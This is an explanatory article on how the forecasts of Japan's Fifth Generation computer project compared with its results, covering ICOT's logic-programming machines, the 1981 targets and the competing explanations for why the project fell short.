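# How the forecasts of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project turned out, and why

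## What the project promised and how its machines were meant to reason

The Fifth Generation project was a Japanese national research programme that began in 1982. It aimed to build a new kind of computer that would reason with stored knowledge, whereas existing machines mostly did arithmetic. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) funded the work. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), a research centre in Tokyo, ran the project until the early 1990s and built machines with hundreds of processors working in parallel.

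The name comes from counting generations of computers by their components: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then chips with more and more transistors. The planners wanted the fifth generation to change the computer's basic design and uses as well. They also set numerical targets for what the new machines would do by about 1990 in translation, conversation and the board game Go, so their forecasts can be checked.

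### Who planned it, and why

MITI gave the planning to the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit backed by government and industry. In 1979 JIPDEC set up a committee under Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, and asked it what sort of computer the 1990s would need. The members came from universities, government laboratories, the telephone company and manufacturers such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who headed the information sciences division of the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory, chaired the subcommittee on basic theory and later became ICOT's research director.

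The committee's first findings came out in English in autumn 1981 as JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (the "1981 report"). That October, MITI held a conference to announce the project alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. The news alarmed governments and computer makers abroad, and their alarm grew after Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck published a book about the project in 1983.

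The committee's case was partly social. Japan supplied only about 15% of its own energy and 0.3% of its own oil, and people aged 65 or over would make up 12% of the population by 1990. Computer control had made factories far more productive, while farms, fisheries, shops and offices had hardly changed. Computers that could handle documents, speech and some judgement might help there. The committee was overoptimistic in seeing "indications" that the new machines could make Japan fully self-sufficient in food.

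The other part was about Japan's place in the world. Its computer makers had mostly followed foreign designs, and the committee wanted the country to stop playing "catch-up" and lead, partly for the bargaining power this would bring. JIPDEC's fuller research and development plan, *第5世代のコンピュータ 研究開発計画* (1982), gave the more practical reason that Western countries were becoming wary of sharing their most advanced technology, so Japan could not count on following them for much longer.

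### Organisation, stages and cost

The committee wanted a small, impartial central body, with some staff on loan from government, industry and universities. That body would write the specifications and supervise the work, while manufacturers, laboratories and universities would do much of the research. ICOT, founded in 1982, took on the central role.

The plan divided ten years of work into three stages. Researchers would first work out the basic techniques, then build medium-sized experimental machines, then the full prototype. They would start with six candidate hardware designs, cut them to three in the middle stage, and finish with one or two. In practice the stages covered fiscal years 1982–84, 1985–88 and 1989–92. The Japanese fiscal year ends in March, so the project closed in March 1993, after eleven years.

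The official final evaluation, 電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会's *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (1993), puts the cost of those eleven years at about ¥54 billion. Other accounts give a little under ¥57 billion and an end date of 1994. The higher figure probably includes some of the cost of a two-year follow-on project, begun in fiscal 1993, to move ICOT's software onto ordinary computers.

Dollar figures differ much more, because the yen roughly doubled in value during the project. ¥54 billion is about $216 million at the 1982 rate of roughly 250 yen to the dollar, and about $430 million at the 1992 rate of roughly 125. The $320 million often quoted alongside the ¥57 billion implies a rate of about 178.

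### Logic programming

An ordinary program is a list of instructions for the computer to carry out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules instead, and the computer derives answers from them by inference. Prolog is the best-known language of this kind. Here is a very small Prolog program about travel:

```
flight(tokyo, sapporo).
train(tokyo, nagoya).
train(nagoya, kyoto).

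route(X, Y) :- flight(X, Z), flight(Z, Y).
route(X, Y) :- train(X, Z), train(Z, Y).
```

The first three lines are facts: there is a flight from Tokyo to Sapporo, and so on. The last two are rules. The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and the capital letters stand for places that the computer has to fill in. The first rule means that there is a route from X to Y if there is a flight from X to some place Z and a flight from Z to Y. The second rule is the same, with trains.

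Suppose someone asks for a route from Tokyo to Kyoto. Prolog tries the first rule and finds the flight to Sapporo, but no flight from Sapporo to Kyoto. It goes back to check for other flights from Tokyo and finds none, so it moves on to the second rule. There it finds the train to Nagoya and the train from Nagoya to Kyoto, and answers yes. Prolog goes back automatically whenever it reaches a dead end, without the programmer having to write instructions for it.

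Two things about this appealed to the planners. The programmer describes the problem and leaves much of the search to the machine, which might ease what people then called the "software crisis", the rising cost of writing programs. And the two rules don't really have to take turns. One processor could follow the flights while another follows the trains, so a program with thousands of rules might keep a great many processors busy. (How to share out the work without losing the benefits of logic is a much harder question than this example suggests.)

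The committee therefore took Prolog as the starting point for a "core language". The hardware would execute this language directly, and all the project's software would run on top of it.

### Knowledge bases and the machine around them

A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules about a subject; the travel program's has five entries. An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules taken from human specialists, for example to suggest a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms. The planners had large expert systems in mind, and in 1982 they also imagined several working on a problem together, as a physician and a surgeon might to agree on a diagnosis. Each system would need to reason about the others' knowledge and how they had reached their conclusions.

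The 1981 design had three main parts, each with a counterpart in an ordinary computer:

- An inference machine would replace the central processor.
- A knowledge base machine would replace the main memory and file system.
- An "intelligent interface" would replace the usual input and output devices, so that people could use speech, pictures and everyday language.

The design reflected the committee's view of why artificial intelligence had not got further. Programs that understood language could handle only small vocabularies and narrow subjects. In the 1981 report, the committee blamed researchers who lost interest once they had solved a problem in principle, computers designed for arithmetic, and the labour of entering data. It considered the lack of computing power the worst of these, but gave no measurements to support that. If the real obstacle was the labour of writing down what people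 know, ICOT could build a machine as fast as planned and still have nothing that could translate a newspaper.

### The targets

The committee set these targets, most of them with a halfway mark:

| Area | Halfway target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Translation between several languages | 5,000 words | 100,000 words; 90% accuracy, with people correcting the rest; at most 30% of the cost of human translation |
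| Question answering in professional fields | 2,000 words and 1,000 rules | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
| Typing from speech | Hundreds to thousands of words, in simple sentences | About 10,000 words, with automatic correction of errors |
| Spoken conversation | Several thousand words | About 10,000 words; natural conversation |
| Images | About 10,000 | About 100,000, each retrievable in a tenth of a second on average |
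| Go | "Amateur subgrade 10" | "Amateur grade 1" |
| Knowledge base machine | 2,000 rules and 1 million data items | 20,000 rules and 100 million data items |
| Inference speed | None given | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS |
| Chip designs | One million transistors per chip | Ten million transistors per chip |
| Complete system | Experimental machines | Prototype by 1990 |

Some of these targets are hard to score. The committee didn't define "90% accuracy" in translation, which could mean 90% of words or 90% of sentences, and it gave no test for "natural conversation". The chip target was to design processors that made full use of ten million transistors. The committee expected chips with that many transistors to be available by around 1990 regardless of the project.

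Go is one of the clearer cases, because players earn their ranks by winning games. Amateurs move up through the *kyu* grades, which count down to first kyu, and then the *dan* grades, which count up from first dan. "Subgrade" and "grade" look like translations of kyu and dan, so the final target was almost certainly first dan, the level of a good club player. Even if it was first kyu, one rank lower, the verdict would hardly change.

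It seems fair to treat the committee's numbers as forecasts, though ones it expected to adjust. The committee expected the project's machines to become the core computers of the 1990s, and it set a date for the prototype. Other parts of its thinking sound more like aspirations than a forecast. It wanted ambitious targets to encourage original research, planned to review them every three or four years, and thought that finding a dead end early was as valuable as a success.

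### What the speed target asked for

LIPS stands for logical inferences per second. One inference is one step of a syllogism: every train from Tokyo stops at Nagoya, this is a train from Tokyo, so it stops at Nagoya. The Kyoto query above takes about half a dozen such steps.

The committee estimated that the computers of 1981 ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. The target range, 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, was 1,000 times faster if measured from the fastest of those computers to the bottom of the range, and 100,000 times faster if measured from the slowest to the top. Over ten years, the smaller gain means doubling the speed every year, and the larger one means doubling it about every seven months.

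It may seem odd to want so much speed when a machine of 1981 could answer the Kyoto query in under a thousandth of a second. The trouble is that dead ends multiply. If a problem takes ten steps and there are ten rules to try at each step, there are ten billion paths to search. At 100,000 LIPS that takes more than a day, even counting just one inference per path. At a billion LIPS it takes ten seconds. (With two more steps, the fast machine needs about a quarter of an hour, so speed alone only goes so far.)

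LIPS is also an imprecise unit. The committee estimated that one inference took an ordinary computer between 100 and 1,000 instructions, so a billion LIPS equals at least 100 billion instructions per second. The project's big parallel "data flow" machine, in which each operation runs as soon as its inputs arrive, was meant to execute 1 to 10 billion instructions per second, using 1,000 to 10,000 processors. At 100 instructions per inference, the higher figure equals 100 million LIPS, which just reaches the bottom of the LIPS target range. To reach the top, the special hardware would have to perform each inference in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer needed.

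In March 1982 the planners kept the speed target, now with about 1,000 processors in mind, but they had already begun to change other parts of the plan. JIPDEC's plan that month listed ten research themes, down from 26 in the 1981 report. The translation figures stayed the same. The target vocabulary for speech input rose to 50,000 words, with 95% of words recognised, for several speakers who pronounced their Japanese carefully. The table of basic applications no longer included Go, and ICOT later dropped or shrank other goals.

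## Which targets were met, and did the project succeed?

ICOT met one of the thirteen targets in the table below, partly met two, and missed or dropped nearly all the others. But it built a large, fast parallel computer for logic programs, which its researchers by then regarded as their main job. In 1992, people could therefore call the project a great success or a failure, depending on what they thought it had promised.

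The scoring takes each target as the committee wrote it in 1981 and asks what ICOT did about it. The committee's date was 1990, but ICOT gets credit here for anything it finished before the project closed in March 1993. "Dropped" means that ICOT stopped pursuing the target, and "missed" means that the result fell short. "Too vague" means that no result could have settled the matter. The last column gives the approximate year in which someone, anywhere, clearly passed the mark. (An obscure laboratory system may have got there earlier.)

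| Final target | Verdict | First met elsewhere, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: 100,000 words, 90% accuracy | Dropped | No firm date, as "90%" had no stated measure; on most readings about 2016, by neural networks trained on translated text |
| Question answering: 5,000 words, 10,000 rules | Missed | About 2023, by large language models, without hand-written rules |
| Typing from speech: 10,000 words | Dropped | 1990 with a pause after each word, 1997 without; statistical models trained on recordings |
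| Natural spoken conversation | Dropped | No test stated; on most readings 2023–24, by large language models with speech |
| Identifying several hundred speakers by voice | Dropped | About 1995, by statistical models of voices |
| 100,000 images, each retrievable in a tenth of a second | Dropped | Probably about 2000, by ordinary databases on faster hardware |
| Go at amateur first dan | Missed | About 2009, by programs that played out thousands of random games from each position |
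| System for understanding algebraic formulas | Too vague | No date possible |
| Knowledge base of 20,000 rules and 100 million data items | Partly met, at best | Early 1990s for the data, by commercial parallel databases |
| 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | Met at the bottom of the range, about two years late | Not applicable |
| Parallel machine with 1,000 to 10,000 processors | Missed; the largest had 512 | 1986–87, by American parallel computers |
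| Processor designs using ten million transistors | Missed | About 1998, by commercial processors |
| Complete prototype by 1990 | Partly met: about 1992, without speech or pictures | Not applicable |

The speaker, algebra and processor-count targets come from the detailed tables in JIPDEC's 1981 report, which also set many smaller goals for components and design tools.

The missing measure for translation matters because 90% accuracy is much harder to achieve for whole sentences than for words. If a program gets 90% of words right and its errors fall at random, it will get only about 35% of ten-word sentences completely right (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). To get 90% of those sentences right, it would need to get about 99% of words right. The committee expected human translators to handle "the remaining 10%", which suggests that it was thinking of whole sentences or passages.

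The verdict on question answering is the most open to argument. ICOT demonstrated programs that reasoned about specialist subjects, though none seems to have combined 10,000 rules with a 5,000-word vocabulary. The Go target is easier to judge, because no program of the early 1990s played near first dan. ICOT returned to the game later with Go Generation, a program written as an exercise in parallel software.

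The committee's forecast of ten million transistors per chip was about right for memory but about eight years too early for processors. A dynamic memory (DRAM) chip uses roughly one transistor per bit, and Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, noted in 1984 that manufacturers had already announced one-megabit chips. They had samples of 16-megabit chips by about 1990. Processors, whose circuits are much less regular, developed more slowly. Intel's 486, a leading processor of 1989, had about 1.2 million transistors.

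### The machines and how fast they ran

ICOT first built a single-processor computer, the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI). It was to run at 30,000 LIPS, according to Gaines, and to be working by December 1983. The planned speed was well below the 100,000 to 1 million LIPS that the 1981 report had set for a personal logic machine, but the second model reached a few hundred thousand. ICOT wrote the PSI's whole operating system in an extended form of Prolog, which was good evidence that logic programming could handle more than toy problems.

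The engineers next connected PSIs together. ICOT's description *Multi-PSI* explains that they reused the PSI's processor and had to design only a new network controller. The resulting machine had up to 64 processors, and programmers could test parallel software on it before the final hardware was ready.

That final hardware was the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM). ICOT and the manufacturers built five models to compare designs. The largest, PIM/p, had up to 512 processors in groups of eight that each shared a memory, according to *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*. That was about half the planned number of processors.

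All the PIMs ran KL1, a parallel logic language that uses committed choice. Each KL1 rule begins with a test, and once a rule passes, the program commits to it and discards the alternatives. This makes parallel work much easier to organise, but KL1 doesn't go back from a dead end as Prolog does. If the travel program committed to the flight to Sapporo, it would never find the train to Kyoto unless the programmer had explicitly programmed the search.

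How fast was PIM? There are three figures:

- *Report on ICOT*, an outside evaluator's report from 1992, credits ICOT with achieving its goal of 100 million LIPS.
- Feigenbaum, whose book had helped to spread alarm about the project, and his co-authors put the measured speed at 150 million.
- ICOT's own summary, *What is PIM?*, gives about 250 million for a full PIM/p.

The last figure looks like a calculation. ICOT measured 300,000 to 600,000 steps per second on a single processor and then seems to have multiplied by 512. The lower end of that range gives 154 million, which is close to Feigenbaum's figure, so his may be partly a calculation too. The test program was also easy, since it only joined two lists. Real programs would have run more slowly because processors have to wait for one another and send messages.

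Even so, all three figures fall within the target range. ICOT also needed fewer instructions per inference than the committee had expected. It equated 250 million inferences per second with 3.6 billion ordinary instructions per second, or about 14 instructions per inference, while the committee had assumed 100 to 1,000. The speed target was hard, and ICOT deserves credit for meeting it.

### The software

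ICOT had less to show for the knowledge base machine, and at best partly met that target. Its first attempt was a database machine called Delta, which *Research and development*, an ICOT paper from the mid-1980s, presents as a first step. ICOT then moved most of the work into software. When Hermenegildo visited in 1988, he found the Kappa database project in the same laboratory as PIM, as he describes in *A Trip Report*. Kappa could store a table inside a cell of another table, which suits irregular material such as records of genes. This made Kappa a useful database, but doesn't show that ICOT could manage 20,000 rules alongside 100 million data items.

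The theorem prover MGTP more plausibly produced a scientific result. It tries to build an example that satisfies a set of logical conditions, and if every attempt fails, it has proved that no example exists. In 1993 researchers used it to settle several open questions about quasigroups, which are multiplication tables in which each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. ICOT also tried using MGTP to generate programs from their specifications.

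HELIC-II reasoned about criminal law. One part applied the articles of the penal code as rules, and another searched old cases for similar points, because courts often have to interpret a word in a statute, such as "intent". The program then assembled arguments for different conclusions. It was an interesting design for an expert system, but lawyers never came to rely on it. Feigenbaum and his co-authors found that all of ICOT's applications remained demonstrations.

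ICOT also kept working on written language. *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (Fuchi, 1987), a paper by ICOT's director for a translation conference, reports timings for the grammatical analysis of English sentences. An older program took 112.5 seconds to analyze one sentence, while ICOT's newer one took 1.75. Both ran on an ordinary VAX computer, so the gain came from better software (including a different compiler), not special hardware. But the sentence had five possible grammatical structures, and finding all five quickly doesn't establish which one the writer meant.

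### How the goals narrowed

The biggest change to the plan came early. By August 1984, the project had cut back its work on vision, speech understanding and translation but kept its work on reasoning, written language and "intelligent programming", according to a *New York Times* article summarised in *Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Laws, 1984). The newspaper article also reported a 50% cut in funding for the second stage.

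This was a cut to the planned budget, but actual spending was still rising. The American magazine Creative Computing (1984) reported that the government's contribution had grown from ¥2.7 billion in 1983 to ¥5.1 billion in 1984. Fuchi didn't seem to mind the cut much, and said he had found it "rather difficult to spend 100 billion yen". The project cost a little over half that.

Officials gave several reasons for dropping goals. One was that it was natural to narrow aims that had been vague at the start, which is unconvincing for speech and translation, since the committee had set numerical targets for both. Another was that private companies were already working on these problems, and the evidence supports this well for translation. *JTEC Panel Report on Machine Translation in Japan* (Carbonell, Rich and colleagues, 1992) reports that 19 of the 28 organisations an American panel visited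 in Japan in November 1990 were developing translation systems. The panel also visited ICOT, which was not among the 19.

The shortage of people was probably just as important. ICOT had about 50 researchers in 1984 and wanted 100, but Japan had few AI specialists and the companies didn't want to lend more of them. A staff of that size could hardly have built a new kind of computer while also solving speech, vision, translation and Go.

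In 1987 Fuchi told a translation conference that the project "does not directly include machine translation". A separate national project had taken over the electronic dictionaries, and ICOT now saw its role as supplying basic techniques. Gaines, in *Sixth Generation Computing*, went further, writing that ICOT's activities involved no direct research on AI or on how people use computers. That is too strong, since ICOT did work on written language, but it shows how different the project already looked from the one Japan had announced in 1981.

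### The case for success

In 1992 a number of foreign computer scientists evaluated the project, and several praised it highly. Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, judged it "an outstanding success" in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992). He thought so mainly because ICOT had shown that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, that parallel processing brought enormous gains, and that writing software in logic was efficient. He also concluded that the project's main hypotheses had all proved sound.

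Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist, gave a more measured and more useful account in *Report* (Shapiro 1992). He judged the project against its goals as he had understood them ten years earlier, which were to build an integrated computer system for handling knowledge and to raise Japan's standing by producing original research. He thought ICOT had fully achieved both. He and others who believed in the approach had also hoped that by 1992 logic programming would be proven superior and commercial products would be well on the way, but neither had happened. He thought ICOT's applications showed that the approach was practical, but not that it was conclusively better than the alternatives.

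Shapiro thought one reason was that little time was left to write applications once the hardware and software were ready. He gave more weight to the artificial setting in which ICOT had written them. A hospital or factory that needs a program will soon find out whether it is any good, but a research centre choosing its own examples may not. This is a fair defence of the technology, though it also means nobody had yet tested the claim that mattered most to MITI and the manufacturers.

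Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called the project a "major success", though he conceded that some of its estimates for speech had been too ambitious. He thought the most valuable part was the planning, which had brought experts together and given Japanese industry a shared view of the future. The IPSJ Computer Museum, which belongs to Japan's main computing society, describes the PIM system as the world's fastest and largest computer for processing knowledge, though it had few competitors.

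Most of these people had ties to the project. Moto-oka's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, the volume from the 1981 launch conference, lists Bibel, Treleaven and Feigenbaum among the invited lecturers. Bibel had known the project's leaders since 1979 and spent about two weeks at ICOT in 1990. He disclosed both ties. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund also wrote of an "outstanding success" while thanking project members he had worked with. Shapiro had visited ICOT in its first year, and his language, Concurrent Prolog, was a forerunner of KL1.

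None of this makes them wrong. Hardly anyone outside that circle knew enough to judge a parallel logic machine, and Feigenbaum reported that the applications went unused despite his connection. But people who had spent years on logic programming were likely to ask whether the project had advanced logic programming. Similar caution applies to the official final evaluation, because the committee that wrote it existed, according to its name, to promote the technology.

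### The case for failure

The press took a harsher view. The *New York Times* story of 5 June 1992, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the project as "fizzling to a close" without meeting many of its goals or producing technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government had just offered to give the software away to anyone, including foreigners. Shapiro saw this as keeping a promise to share the results, and he had a point, but the offer also suggests that the software had little commercial value, since companies don't usually give valuable software to their competitors.

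Fuchi came close to accepting the charge. He told the paper that critics had first called the project reckless and now complained "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". According to the story, the project did have one benefit, which was that it trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

The lack of customers is the strongest evidence on this side. Feigenbaum and his co-authors praised KL1 as an excellent system and accepted that the hardware had reached its planned speed, but found that the manufacturers had become disenchanted because there was no stream of applications that customers found useful and the language was outside the mainstream. No manufacturer turned the machines into a successful product. During the two follow-on years, *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) compared the original hardware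 with a version of KL1 for ordinary Unix workstations.

### Which yardstick?

The two sides agree on most of the facts and mainly disagree about what the project should have delivered. There are at least three possible answers.

Judged against the targets in the 1981 report, the project mostly failed. It did very well on raw speed but badly on nearly everything the speed was meant to make possible.

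The project mostly succeeded by ICOT's narrower plan, which was to build a parallel inference machine, a language for it and enough software to show that it worked. ICOT did all three, but the machine was later and slower than forecast. Gaines reported in 1984 that it was due late that year and would ultimately reach 1 billion LIPS. The finished PIMs arrived about seven years later and managed perhaps a quarter of that speed. ICOT had also made success easier by removing the hardest parts of the plan.

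By the third yardstick, its image abroad, the project failed badly. Creative Computing told its readers to expect machines that would learn and make decisions in ways people had thought only humans could. *Supercomputers* (1983), a January memo from the US Intelligence Community Staff, asked three agencies what a successful Japanese machine would mean for them, and attached the translation and inference targets. ICOT was not responsible for all of this image. Gaines complained that much of the press had confused the Fifth Generation project with Japan's separate programme for fast numerical supercomputers.

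Economists have also used the project to study whether a consortium of government and industry is a good way to do basic research (Odagiri 1997, *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*). A consortium could do such research well without ever bringing a product to market.

The 1981 report is the right standard for judging the forecasts because the committee published its numbers before anyone knew which goals would be hard. ICOT settled on its narrower plan after it had begun to find out.

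## Why the reasoning machines fell short

ICOT reached its speed target but missed nearly all the goals that the speed was meant to serve. The three usual explanations are that ordinary processors caught up with special ones, that logic programming was too weak a method for the tasks, and that an "AI winter" (the fall in funding and commercial interest in AI that began in the late 1980s) ended demand. Several people who knew ICOT well also blamed how MITI and the companies organised the work. Each explanation has some evidence behind it, but they explain different failures. Competition from ordinary processors can explain why nobody bought the machines, but not why the machines couldn't translate a newspaper.

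### The hardware race

A commodity processor is a general-purpose chip sold in large numbers for many uses. A processor designed for logic programs can outperform it at running them, but only a small market pays for the design. According to *Report on ICOT*, sales of the commodity processor pay for so much improvement that it eventually competes even at tasks it doesn't suit.

Improvements in commodity chips can erase a specialized machine's lead before it goes on sale. Suppose engineers design a machine that would run logic programs ten times as fast as today's commodity chips, and commodity chips double in speed every 18 months. If the machine takes four years to build, commodity chips will be about 6.3 times as fast by then (2 to the power 48/18), and the machine will be only about 1.6 times as fast as they are. If it takes five years, it will have no lead.

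ICOT did run late. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, put its hardware one or two years behind schedule.

The PSI, ICOT's single-processor machine, lost its lead to commercial workstations. Its second model ran at a few hundred thousand LIPS. By about 1990, manufacturers were selling workstations with reduced instruction set (RISC) processors, whose simple instructions run very fast, and programmers had written compilers that translated Prolog into those instructions. Keith Clark (1992), in his *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, judged that such compilers gave "comparable performance" to the PSI on $5,000 workstations, which also ran the Unix tools people depended on. He gave no measurements, but a good compiler on such a workstation probably managed a few hundred thousand LIPS on the usual list-joining tests. Warren, who had written the first Prolog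 compiler, agreed in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that advanced RISC processors now equalled or beat the PSI.

PIM, the parallel machine, compared better with commercial computers. Warren thought that commercial parallel machines such as the Sequent Symmetry and the new Butterfly might come close to it if someone moved ICOT's software to them. The Symmetry seems a poor example, since it had at most 30 processors and the largest PIM had 512. *Report on ICOT*, however, says that PIM's processors still ran KL1 faster than standard ones and that no more suitable machine was available. That was probably true in June 1992, but not for long. The American company Thinking Machines had already announced the CM-5, a parallel computer built from ordinary RISC processors, and by 1993 Los Alamos National Laboratory had one with 1,024 processors.

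American firms such as Symbolics had already failed in a similar way with computers designed to run Lisp, the language that most AI researchers in the United States used. The market for these computers collapsed from about 1987, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Clark attributed the collapse to good compilers that made Lisp as fast, or nearly as fast, on general-purpose machines. ICOT lacked the Lisp companies' paying customers and well-established language, so its hardware would have struggled even if everything else had gone well.

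The planners could have foreseen this, because in their 1981 report they expected the processor of a large computer to fit on a single chip. But they seem to have thought of such chips mainly as parts for their own machines, not as something any competitor could buy.

ICOT's defenders have a good answer to part of this. ICOT couldn't wait for the CM-5, because it needed a parallel machine years earlier to learn how to program one. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, who had worked at ICOT, acknowledged the charge that it had tried "to naively leapfrog" RISC. He replied that ICOT had started from languages and applications and worked down to the hardware, while commercial makers started from fast hardware and worked up. He expected the two approaches to meet, and thought it unclear who would then be better placed. (When parallel computers did become common, most programmers used extensions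 of ordinary languages.)

This is a fair defence of PIM as a laboratory instrument. But if workstations ran logic programs about as well as the PSI did, they should have run ICOT's applications about as well too. Competition from workstations deprived ICOT of a market for its hardware, but people could still write a translator in Prolog.

### What committed choice gave up

ICOT's change of language did more direct damage to the idea of a reasoning machine. Here are the two rules of the travel program in KL1's committed-choice style, with a bar at the point where the program discards the alternatives:

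```
route(X, Y) :- flight(X, Z) | flight(Z, Y).
route(X, Y) :- train(X, Z)  | train(Z, Y).
```

(This is a sketch. Real KL1 allows only simple built-in tests before the bar.)

Both tests pass for a trip from Tokyo to Kyoto, so the computer may commit to either rule. The first leaves it stuck in Sapporo, while the second takes it through Nagoya to Kyoto. The same program with the same facts can therefore succeed or fail, depending on which test finishes first.

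In Prolog, "no" means that no route follows from the facts and rules, whereas a failure in the committed-choice version means only that one attempt went wrong. Warren objected that such a language gives "no declarative view of the problem" and that, at best, the program describes a parallel procedure for solving it. KL1 also left much of the search to the programmer. To find every route, the programmer had to write a program that followed the flights and the trains separately and merged the results.

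Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* that ICOT's designers left out Prolog's way of going back from dead ends because it becomes complex on a parallel machine. Two processors working on different parts of one answer may share a value, such as the city where the traveller changes. If one of them reaches a dead end and goes back, the other has to undo everything it based on that value. Clark added that ICOT also needed to write an operating system in the language, and that no other logic language of the time could do this efficiently on a parallel machine. Prolog's method doesn't suit an operating system, which can't undo actions such as printing a page.

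Clark disclosed that he was one of the inventors of committed choice, and that he believed he, Steve Gregory and Ehud Shapiro had helped persuade ICOT to adopt it in 1983. By 1992 he was inclined to agree with Warren that newer languages, which kept more of Prolog's character, would make a better starting point, though he noted that this was hindsight.

Kazunori Ueda, who designed the language behind KL1, defended committed choice as a foundation on which people could build other languages. In the mid-1980s he showed that search was still possible, because a compiler could turn some Prolog search programs into committed-choice programs that collect all the answers. But Körner and colleagues note that KL1 remained a committed-choice language to the end, although its name (Kernel Language 1) suggested that ICOT hoped to recover Prolog's search eventually. They think the loss arguably reduced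 the project's impact. Meanwhile, groups in Europe and the United States ran full Prolog in parallel, in systems such as Aurora and &-Prolog. Hermenegildo, one of Körner's co-authors, developed &-Prolog. These systems mostly ran on much smaller machines than PIM, so they don't prove that ICOT could have kept Prolog on 512 processors.

Carl Hewitt, an American computer scientist, criticized logic programming more broadly. He had designed Planner, an earlier AI language, and considers Prolog basically a subset of it. He then designed the Actor model, in which independent parts of a program compute by sending each other messages. In *Inconsistency Robustness for Logic Programs*, Hewitt (2009) argues that logic can't be the foundation of all computing, because nobody can always deduce which of two messages will arrive first. He also considers ICOT's languages slower and less modular than message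 passing, and counts them among the main causes of ICOT's commercial failure.

The argument about messages seems right, but it has little to do with the 1981 targets, because a translation program doesn't need to deduce the order of its messages. The complaint about speed and modularity is more relevant to sales. But Hewitt was comparing ICOT's approach with his own Actor model, which didn't produce a translator or a strong Go player either.

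Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, took the opposite view. In passages that Hewitt quotes, he says he was "delighted" by ICOT's focus on logic and that he most values the discovery that deduction could cover all of computation. He argues that a logic program combines the logic of the problem with a way of searching, and that a programmer can improve the search without changing the logic. This is a good defence of Prolog but a weaker one of KL1, in which the computer's choice of rule can change the answer.

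### Rules written by hand

Even if ICOT had kept Prolog's search, it would still have needed rules for an expert system to search. Somebody has to get these by interviewing specialists, who often can't say exactly how they reach a judgement. Each new rule may also conflict with the old ones, so it has to be tested. A faster computer shortens the tests, but it doesn't shorten the interviews. If a team can agree on, write and test five rules a day, the 10,000 rules in the question-answering target take 2,000 working days, or more than eight years.

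Expert systems also need work after they are built. The American computer maker Digital Equipment used one called XCON to choose the parts for customers' orders. By the late 1980s it had roughly 10,000 rules, and staff had to revise close to half of them every year as the products changed.

Such a program also fails outside the subject its programmers had in mind. The travel program can't tell anyone what to do when a typhoon closes the line to Nagoya, because nobody wrote a rule about typhoons, and running the program at a billion LIPS wouldn't supply one.

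Translation makes this much worse, because ordinary sentences draw on knowledge about almost anything. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know that a box is usually too big for a writing pen but fits inside a child's playpen. A rule about boxes and pens would resolve this sentence, but other sentences would need rules of their own. ICOT's fast grammatical analysis did not supply that kind of knowledge.

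Hand-written rules did work in narrow fields. In 1994, Stanford University News Service reported on a panel, led by Feigenbaum, that had studied expert systems in Japanese industry. One company, Sekisui, estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year. Feigenbaum was a leading advocate of expert systems and was probably inclined to look for successes, but the saving is concrete. Japanese companies were also getting this value from rules without a parallel inference machine, which is evidence against the need for one.

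### Did the AI winter do it?

ICOT kept its funding through the AI winter of the late 1980s. The Lisp machine market collapsed from 1987, and the US Defense Department's research agency cut its AI spending at about the same time. But ICOT's annual budget, about ¥5.1 billion in 1984, stayed at roughly ¥5 billion to ¥6 billion through the middle stage and rose to a peak of about ¥7.2 billion in 1991. It fell by about half only in 1992, as the work was finishing.

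The important retreats also came too early for the winter to have caused them. ICOT had cut back speech, vision and translation by 1984. In his 1992 keynote speech, reproduced in the Office of Naval Research Asian Office's *Scientific Information Bulletin* (1992), Fuchi recalled that the planners had dropped translation from the list of goals even before that, by the time the project began, because nobody could complete "a highly intelligent system in ten years". The shortage of money from industry began just as early. According to Cusumano, MITI's original, larger budget had counted on contributions from the companies, but they declined.

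The AI winter may have made it harder to sell an AI computer in 1992, especially abroad. But even abroad, the winter looks more like another result of the weaknesses that hurt ICOT than a separate cause. Customers stopped buying Lisp machines when workstations became good enough, and many companies lost interest in expert systems when they found out how much the rules cost to maintain. ICOT faced both problems. Feigenbaum's panel found interest in expert systems in Japan, so a general loss of faith in AI probably did not decide the outcome there.

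### Applications without users

The organisational explanation starts with the companies' lack of enthusiasm. They sent researchers at the government's expense, but Cusumano found that only Mitsubishi Electric, which built the hardware, seemed very keen. He thought the project's structure was partly to blame. In earlier joint projects, a small staff made plans and the companies did the work themselves. ICOT brought people together in shared laboratories with common targets, so no company could easily use the money for its own research or get ahead of the others with the results. Many Japanese laboratories had PSI machines by 1989, but few researchers outside ICOT's projects seemed to use them.

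Staffing made this harder. Warren wrote that most of ICOT's researchers came from the companies on three-year assignments and that, as far as he knew, ICOT couldn't choose most of them itself. He considered this a handicap that comparable institutes in Europe and the United States didn't have.

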